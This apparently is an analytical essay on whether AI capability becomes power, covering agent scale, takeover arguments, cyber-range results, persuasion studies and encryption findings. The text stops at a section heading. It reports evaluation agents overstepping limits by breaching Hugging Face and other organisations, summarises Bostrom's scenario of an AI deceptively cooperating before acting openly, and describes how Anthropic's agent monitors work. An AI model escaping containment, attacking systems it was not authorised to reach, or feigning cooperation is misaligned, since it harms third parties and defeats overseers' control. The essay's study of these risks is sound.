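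OpenAI's use of agents has grown much faster than its models' benchmark scores. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. Each day, researchers each ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae. Yet on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch measures across the industry. The two indexes use different benchmarks, so even this small difference may not be real. But much of the increase in agent use is only months old, and its effects may not have reached finished models yet.

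OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means that 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, so each person is about 1.7 times as productive. People may be poor at answering hypothetical questions like this, but the implied gain is much smaller than the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, perhaps because the question makes people consider everything their colleagues do, including the work they can't yet hand to an agent.

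OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than their agents at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. One told the company he had no confidence that this advantage would last.

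## The argument that capability gives power

Agents that finish more of a researcher's tasks make the people who use them more productive. A further claim is that this capability gives power to the AI systems themselves. The classic arguments for that claim start from how people came to dominate other animals, rather than from benchmarks or workplace data.

### Claws, gorillas and superpowers

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case in *The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He describes the world of five million years ago, when predators had claws and their prey had shells, horns or venom, while the ancestors of humans had soft fingers too weak to break a tree. Humans eventually learned to cut stone, which takes steel that no animal grows, by using each tool to make the next. Nobody judging by their ancestors' bodies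 would have predicted this. Yudkowsky asks why an AI on the internet would need someone to build it a robot body before it could do anything interesting.

Yudkowsky also thinks people picture intelligence too narrowly. They imagine a chess grandmaster who can't get a date, and conclude that success also takes charisma, weapons or money. He replies that charisma comes from the brain too, and that guns and money exist because people thought of them.

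The comparison between AI and early humans leaves out the opposition an AI would face. Lions could not understand what early humans were doing or plan to stop them. An AI would start in a world that people already own and guard, and some of those people have spent years thinking about how to contain it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar comparison, known as the gorilla problem. According to Campanella (2024), the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance to the human lineage around ten million years ago. The two species still share almost 98% of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. Russell asks, as The Next Web reports it, whether people can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" among machines far more intelligent than they are. People displaced gorillas to get land and timber, not out of hatred, and the gorillas could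 not stop them.

Russell connects thinking with power through the agent, a system that perceives and acts. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he treats the agent as the central concept of AI, with reasoning, planning and learning "in the service of acting". The connection between thinking and power is less direct for a model that only answers questions.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also starts from the human brain in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2016), which first appeared in 2014. He goes further than the comparison with animals by naming the skills that would matter. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers":

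| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more capable |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

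An AI might not need all six at first, because great skill at AI research could let it build the social skills it lacked. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI comes to make most of its own improvements, prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate, and then acts openly.

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. An AI could therefore be a better hacker than any person without having the hacking superpower, because the rest of the world includes every security team and the AI systems those teams use. If several companies' systems improve at about the same speed, perhaps none will ever have a superpower.

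Opposition matters so much because a skill like trading gives power only while other people keep trading. In a discussion beneath the guide, one participant worried that an AI whose only skill was trading shares could acquire a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would sooner close the stock markets, or make traders turn up in person and sign on paper.

### Legg and Hutter's definition

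Yudkowsky, Russell and Bostrom all use "intelligence" for whatever it is that people have more of than gorillas. A precise definition comes from the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who wanted one that would cover people, animals and machines. Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. A game of chess is one example, and a game of guessing how coins will land is another. Their formula is:

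Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, which they treat as a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of events.
- *μ* is an environment. The sum Σ runs over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
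- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. Most random strings of that length have no short program.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(*π*), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

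Suppose the only two environments were a coin game, which takes 3 bits to describe, and chess, which takes 10. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that played perfect chess and always lost the coin game would score 1/1,024, or about 0.001. An agent that got half the possible reward in each would score about 0.063, more than 60 times as much. For this reason Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, below a simple program that only records which actions have led to reward.

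The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects using Occam's razor to motivate the definition.

The choice of weights matters for power because an agent could score highly and still be hopeless at politics. A program that described human society would be enormously long, so success in human society adds almost nothing to the total. Legg and Hutter could answer that the highest scores require general learning, and that a good enough general learner would master politics too. The theoretical agent with the highest possible score, which they call AIXI, eventually reaches the best possible performance wherever a general agent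 can. But nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter stress that they offer a definition and not a practical test.

They also separate intelligence from success on a particular occasion. In one example, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note, "Yes" is the intelligent answer, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who gives it. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might answer "No" and survive.

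Even on this definition, more intelligence does not guarantee more power in a given environment, because the environment includes the agent's starting position and the effects of its actions. In a locked cell, for example, *V* may be low for every agent.

### Two meanings of intelligence

Anyone who argues from test scores to power has to choose a definition of intelligence. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, more intelligent systems by definition achieve their goals more often on average, but it is doubtful whether the tests measure intelligence in that sense. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are closer than exam questions to what Legg and Hutter had in mind, but they don't require the player to persuade anyone.

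If intelligence means abstract reasoning, the tests measure it fairly well, and it has clearly grown. But the claim that abstract reasoning leads to power then needs evidence. The argument goes wrong if it uses this second meaning to show that AI is becoming more intelligent and the first to show that intelligence brings power.

Scores in different fields tend to rise together, which reduces the problem a little because models may also be getting better at achieving goals in general. However, the benchmarks behind this finding provide little evidence about whether a model could get its way against people who object.

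### Why physicists don't run the world

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a conversation that exposed difficulties with the first meaning in his essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (16 May 2026). He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel (2026) writes that, on that definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

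Skill with abstract concepts does not reliably lead to power either. Physicists don't run the world, and Patel suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with this kind of skill than with height. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning. In the real world, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people see the government that gives him his authority as legitimate. Patel accepts that an AI could seek power and could have a politician's skills, but he claims that training models to be very good at tasks like coding does little to give them those skills.

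The example of the physicists proves less than it seems to, because the best reasoners would rarely be in charge even if reasoning helped people a great deal in gaining power. Suppose that reasoning ability and power both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, which is strong for two human characteristics. The most powerful person in a million would then be about 4.75 standard deviations above average in power, but their expected reasoning ability would be only half as far above average, at about 2.4. Around 9,000 of the million would reason better than someone at that level.

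People also differ from one another much less than they differ from apes, so comparing presidents with physicists can show how much reasoning matters within the human range, but not what would happen far beyond it.

Another reply is that ambition, charisma and willingness to take risks matter as well as reasoning, and that AI systems can learn to act as if they had these traits. A comment on the forum copy of Patel's essay imagines an AI with a great physicist's abstract understanding and Trump's intuitive grasp of people. Nothing rules this out, since models learn from speeches and novels as well as code. But political skill is hard to check quickly. Although people can rate a single conversation as soon as it ends, a politician may need ten years to find out whether a party will stay loyal.

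Authority is harder to acquire by learning because it isn't a skill. A bank moves money for a customer because they hold the account, not because they are clever. An AI gets authority only if people grant it or if it takes control of something that carries authority, such as a password. Trust also takes time to build. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's observation that even an AI that designed its successors could not turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend.

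Patel thinks that intelligence matters much more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who wrote that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. Patel thinks this is because smarter societies save more, cooperate more and can coordinate large projects. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire.

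The figures for countries don't show whether higher test scores make countries richer or the reverse, since rich countries also have better schools and food, which raise scores. Trevithick's life supports the narrower point that intellectual work can mainly benefit people other than those who do it. Patel expects something similar of AI. He thinks everyone else will be outcompeted by automated companies in ordinary commercial ways, rather than outthought by a single AI.

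### Apes, elephants and culture

In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that Bostrom credits a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity with making humans spectacularly more powerful than apes. Much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligent machine's relation to people with a person's relation to a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. An elephant is far more intelligent than a mouse but has almost no control over what mice do.

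In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans dominate through culture, the tools and know-how that groups accumulate over many generations and that no individual could work out alone. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people, who had long lived there, knew how to prepare nardoo, a fern that can slowly poison those who eat it untreated, but the explorers did not. John King, the third man in the party, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

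If Henrich is right, the gorilla problem compares the wrong things. A person alone in a forest has little power over gorillas, while large societies that pass knowledge down through generations have a great deal. We can therefore infer little from the comparison about a single machine that reasons better than anyone.

Participants in the reading group disagreed about how much of human power culture explains. One argued that human intelligence is only just above the level needed to accumulate knowledge, and that people 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to people with modern technology. Another answered that by then humans had already spread across the planet, as chimpanzees never did. The two views are compatible if a small improvement in the brain allowed humans to start accumulating knowledge, and that knowledge produced the rest of their power. Intelligence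 would then be necessary for human power but far from enough to explain it.

Another participant noted that the cultural account could make AI more worrying. If people became powerful because they were better at passing on knowledge, then a further improvement could also bring a large gain in power. AI systems may well have more bandwidth, better storage and faster retrieval than people do.

### Thirty thousand agents at once

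A trained model is a file, and a developer can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. By contrast, raising and educating a person takes about twenty years, and each new generation has to learn to read. When a developer trains a model on something new, every later copy has what the model learned. The model also starts with a good deal of human culture because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

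Copies of a model that are already running do not automatically share what they discover, because the model's weights usually stay fixed while it works. A copy that discovers something has to leave notes for the others, as people do, though it can read and write much faster than people can.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives an idea of the numbers. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If that was the average for the whole month, they worked for:

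30,000 × 24 × 31 ≈ 22.3 million hours

A person who worked eight hours on each of the month's 21 weekdays would work 168 hours, so the agents' total equals the hours of about 133,000 full-time staff. The agents may have done more or less work than that many people would. They are faster than people on tasks they can complete, but they can also spend time waiting for programs to finish or repeating another agent's work, and many of their attempts fail.

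Scale also makes agents harder to supervise. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about one every 80 seconds for each running agent. A person working full time and checking one decision every ten seconds would check about 60,000 in a month, so checking them all would take more than 16,000 people. Anthropic uses software instead. One monitor examines each action before it happens, and it blocked about 21,000 in August, or one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see around 50 of them.

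Running many copies of a model helps less when they all make the same mistakes. If eleven independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. Eleven copies that always agree are right only 70% of the time, the same as a single copy. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because a model chooses its words partly at random, so its copies sometimes disagree.

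Copies don't necessarily work together either. The comment on Patel's essay describes a scenario in which thousands of near-identical copies pursue shared goals in ways that people could hardly prevent or even detect. Anthropic's agents may resemble one another closely, but they work on different tasks. They would act as one group only if they also shared an aim beyond their instructions.

Running AI agents also takes chips, which somebody owns and can switch off. For now the benefits of the agents' work go mainly to Anthropic and its customers, as the benefits of Trevithick's engine went to Britain. The Next Web describes one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, in which companies with 100 people do the work of organisations with 100,000. That would be a large shift of power even if every agent did exactly as it was told, because each person would direct as much work as a thousand people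 do today.

The cultural account therefore weakens the argument that a single brilliant machine would be dangerous, but strengthens the argument that large numbers of AI systems could be, because systems that build on human knowledge and pass on what they learn have much of what made human societies powerful.

### Limiting power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor would limit the power of AI systems rather than their capability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long causal chain between an increase in AI capability and its effect on society. Benefits and risks arise when people put AI to use, which gives companies, customers and regulators many chances to intervene.

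They also think trying to restrict capability itself would be dangerous. Keeping advanced AI in a few trusted hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they instead recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence will make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

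Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises their view that people and organisations would keep most of the control even with far more advanced AI, and that a growing part of people's jobs would be controlling it.

*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) mocks writers who treat artificial general intelligence as an alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent, that will simply dissolve human institutions. Courts, banks and ministries have their own ways of granting and withdrawing authority, and a more intelligent AI does not make these disappear.

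Critics doubt that the history of earlier technologies is a good guide. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* notes that when machines replaced muscle power, people moved to intellectual work. If machines take over that work too, it is unclear what work people would move to next. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people would supervise AI, but supervision is itself intellectual work, and Anthropic already leaves most of it to software. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike any before it. A slow arrival gives people time to adapt, but they can't infer from it how much power AI will eventually have.

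A different problem is that power can build up without anyone deciding to hand it over. O'Reilly published a reply that focuses on scale. An employer who unfairly rejected qualified women or members of minorities used to do so one at a time, with a person making each decision. An automated system can reject far more of them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) adds that AI systems can shape outcomes even when people formally have the last word, because the systems determine which options people see. For example, if software picks three of 500 applicants for a manager to choose from, it has ruled out 497 people before the manager decides.

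Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal works best for a single agent with a known list of permissions. It is harder to apply to thousands of agents that each have modest permissions, because someone would have to work out what the agents can do together.

### A narrower claim

These objections refute the claim that enough intelligence alone will make a system powerful wherever it is. The evidence from human evolution is about societies that faced no opponent able to understand them, and very powerful people owe much of their power to authority that others gave them.

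Capability still matters to how much power an agent has. A more capable agent can do more with the same bank account, the same network connection or the same boss who takes its advice, and thousands of copies can do more still. Because capability multiplies the power that access gives, an agent with wide access gains power each time its developer improves it. An agent with no access has no power, however capable it is.

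Some capabilities, such as breaking into computers or talking employees into sharing passwords, can also increase an AI's access. These matter most because they make it harder for people to compensate for a more capable system by giving it fewer permissions. Bostrom's list is a good guide to these capabilities, but he sets a higher threshold than necessary here, because an AI doesn't have to outdo the rest of the world to get into one badly defended company.

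## Power through computer systems

An AI that can break into computers can widen its own access without anyone granting it. That access can also have physical effects. In November 2026, several British meat suppliers said their fridges had heated up overnight after hackers attacked software that supermarkets use across Europe. Pylas (2026), in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*, does not link that attack to AI, but the case shows that an attack on software may directly affect goods in a warehouse.

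Banks keep balances in software, hospitals keep patient records in it, and grid operators use it to switch equipment on and off. An AI agent that can send commands to these systems can affect them without a robot body. Programming is also one of the fields where models are strongest.

A security flaw is a mistake that lets someone do things a system's owner meant to forbid, such as reading another customer's records. Many machines run the same programs, so one flaw can give an attacker access to many of them. A stolen password can also let someone do these things, because a computer carries out instructions that come with the right password, whoever sent them.

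### Thirty-two steps through a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can attack computer networks by using simulated networks called "cyber ranges". One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete success, in April 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

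Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better at this range. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and in six or more about as often. Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, provides better evidence. The April version never completed it, while the newer one completed it in three of ten attempts.

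Both ranges are easier than a well-defended company. The model starts inside the network, nobody is watching for intruders, and it is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. In a real company, a long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. In a rough calculation, an attacker would finish all 32 steps unnoticed 72% of the time if defenders had a 1% chance of noticing each step, 19% of the time if that chance were 5%, and 3% of the time if it were 10%. Real steps differ in how visible they are, and a fast attacker may finish before anyone reacts.

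AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software. It uses shorter exercises that each test one skill, and measures the horizon at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which raises the implied growth over a year from 2.8 times to 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

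AISI can't tell how much better Mythos Preview is, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limits how much text a model may process. For most tasks, AISI also relies on experts' estimates of how long a human would take. The pre-Mythos trend is more reliable than these weaknesses suggest, since leaving out any one model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

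### A hardened network in December

AISI and the security company SpecterOps spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates a firm that does sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges contained flaws for the model to find, but the designers planted no route into this one and added many of the protections that a careful company would use. AISI gave the model only its goal, which was to take administrator control of the research systems.

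| Range | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* reports that the UK's AI minister said the government had not expected any model to solve the range until the following year. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Headlines gave GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, but that was an unusually quick run.

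AISI was most impressed that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. No model had done this on the earlier ranges.

Several conditions favoured the models. They ran without their usual safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. AISI plans to correct the error and to test attacks from outside the network as well as from inside.

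The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his remark that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

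Because each run costs so little, an attacker would make a large profit even if most companies could resist the attack. Suppose one company network in 20 were weak enough for such a model to break into, and a failed run cost $168, the same as a successful one. An attacker who tried networks at random would pay about 20 × $168, or $3,360, for each break-in.

### What OpenAI means by Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a Critical threshold for cyber skill. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that a model meets this threshold if it can either find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks across hardened systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

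OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold, given the right tools and access. Part of its evidence comes from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. Since its training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra scored 39% on these, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, so the perfect score exaggerated its skill. But during the second test Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it could not have memorized.

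The security company Irregular tested Astra on current, off-the-shelf products with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges and 30% on medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can therefore be at the Critical level and still fail most attempts against moderately difficult targets, because the level depends on whether it can succeed at all without human guidance. AISI's researchers agreed that both Astra models met that level, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

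The designation led OpenAI to restrict access to Astra while leaving its capability in place. The company isolated the model more strictly internally, encrypted saved copies of it, and began to monitor everything its agents write and do. It also began to require an alignment test before staff may use a model with this designation.

### Real companies, reached from tests

By then, agents had escaped from tests and gained access to other organisations' computers. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's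 scoring worked.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI could switch the agents off, but until then it had not identified them as the attackers. It later paused part of its training for two weeks.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, had breached three real organisations. Misconfigured evaluations dating back to April caused the breaches. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

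These cases are better evidence of power than any test range, because the computers belonged to organisations that had not agreed to take part. They also show how incomplete a developer's control of a test can be. However, Anthropic's evaluations were set up wrongly and OpenAI's agents were not fully isolated in practice, so neither case shows models getting out of a carefully sealed system by skill alone. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, responded to the summer's incidents by warning that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough".

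### People who attack with AI

Criminals and governments can use the same capability deliberately. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers connect a model to ordinary hacking tools, and the model plans steps, reads the results and adapts. Some victims temporarily lost services, and others had systems compromised in ways that could let the attackers back in.

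These attacks exploited old weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers nothing that ordinary criminals lacked. The NCSC found that the attacks had changed in their speed, persistence and low cost. This fits the calculation above, in which cheap attempts are worthwhile even when most fail, better than it fits the original research that AISI saw in Zero Energy.

One target of an AI-enabled cyberattack may have been the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people in Britain. It detected an intrusion on 26 November and took several online services down as a precaution. They were still down four days later, though payments continued and the department had no evidence that anyone had taken personal data. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attack was AI-enabled. His office would say only that its speed and nature suggested this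 (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Nobody has said whether AI helped human hackers or ran the attack itself.

The visible harm in this case came from the department switching off its own services as a defence. An attacker can therefore disrupt an institution without controlling any part of it.

### Finding flaws to repair them

Defenders can use the same models to search their own software. PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI offers only to approved security customers, found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. The count comes from tests of a commercial product and still needs confirmation from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. If the flaws are confirmed, each repair will protect every user who installs the update.

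A made-up example shows how much defenders could gain by repairing flaws first. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding any given one. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the defenders repair 16 of the 20, the attacker's chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. It probably falls further if both sides use similar models, because the defender's model has already found the flaws that the attacker's model would find most easily.

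Finding a flaw does not fix it. If a model finds 100 flaws a week and a company's programmers can fix 40, the list of known, unfixed flaws grows by 60 every week. Whitehouse called this problem the most underrated AI threat in October 2025. In The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*, he predicted that organisations able to use AI for defence would do well and that a large part of the economy would go through "quite a painful correction", but that everyone would end up better off.

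Both halves of that prediction look reasonable. Large software companies can check new code before they release it, which attackers can't do. A hospital whose machines are too old to update gains little from knowing their flaws. Haigh now advises organisations to repair weaknesses within hours, to take offline any old system they can't monitor or update, and to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Few organisations work that fast, so attackers may have the advantage for some years wherever repair is slow, even if the best-defended systems become safer than ever.

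### The statement on encryption

Encryption protects data even after a thief has copied it, so a general method of breaking it would be worth far more than a flaw in one program. On 2 December 2026 the US Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement on the subject. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the fullest account of the statement, reports that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies did not name the systems. They had assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. They still called for faster upgrades because they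 expect criminals and hostile states to get similar capabilities.

The newsletter thezvi went further, passing on a remark by the head of the internet company Cloudflare that there are worse things than cracking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. The agencies' statement is not evidence that anyone has broken RSA or any other named system.

The one discovery with published details is narrower. On 30 November Anthropic released papers on results that unreleased Claude models had found about lattice problems, the mathematics behind two new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. One result is a method for quantum computers that solves some of these problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. For example, if an old method takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of size *n* and a new one takes 2^(*n*/2 + 500), the new method is faster only when *n* is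 above 1,000. At *n* = 600, the new method takes 2⁸⁰⁰ steps and the old one takes 2⁶⁰⁰.

Anthropic tried to extend the method to real keys and failed, according to its post, which is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). The company is now less confident in the long-term safety of the kind of lattice that both standards use, but still considers the standards among the strongest available. The attack also needs a quantum computer far more powerful than today's. On the same day as the joint statement, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption, MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports. One reason for the hurry is that spies already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and upgrading the encryption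 can't protect data they have already copied.

### Brief access and lasting control

To have lasting control of a computer system, an agent would have to keep its access after the owner discovered it, and keep running when people wanted to stop it. None of the 2026 cases shows this. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's own evaluation, and Anthropic could halt its tests. The runs on Zero Energy measured how a model gains control of a network. They ended once the model reached its goal, so they did not test whether it could keep control while a security team locked accounts and rebuilt machines.

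Even brief access can do permanent harm, because changing a password doesn't recover a stolen file. Access can also last longer if nobody notices it. OpenAI took a week to identify its agents, which suggests how much time an agent might have even at a company with every reason to watch closely.

These episodes were brief mainly because a developer ran the model and could switch it off. Open-weight models lack this protection because anyone can download and run them. AISI found that open-weight models released from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models, and has since found a smaller gap. Help Net Security puts the latest gap at 4 to 6 months, and Haigh concludes from this that models as good at hacking as Astra will probably be available to download during 2027. A company that expels such a model from its network will have no way to stop the next attempt,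 because the model will be running on someone else's computer.

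## Power through persuasion and delegated authority

An AI can gain power without breaking into anything, either by persuading people or by being given authority to act for them. Persuasion changes what people believe or do, but they still make the decision, whereas delegation lets the AI decide or act for them, perhaps without anyone reviewing the decision. A company can lock a hacked account, but it is harder to undo a decision that an AI convinced its staff to make, or that the company had authorised an AI to make.

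### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how many more points each kind of persuader shifted participants' ratings than the control conversation did.

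| Persuaders | Number | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | 6 | about 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

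In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. That is more than three times as much, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain. Gifts from a £1 windfall may also be weak evidence of how people would treat their savings.

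### What makes a model persuasive

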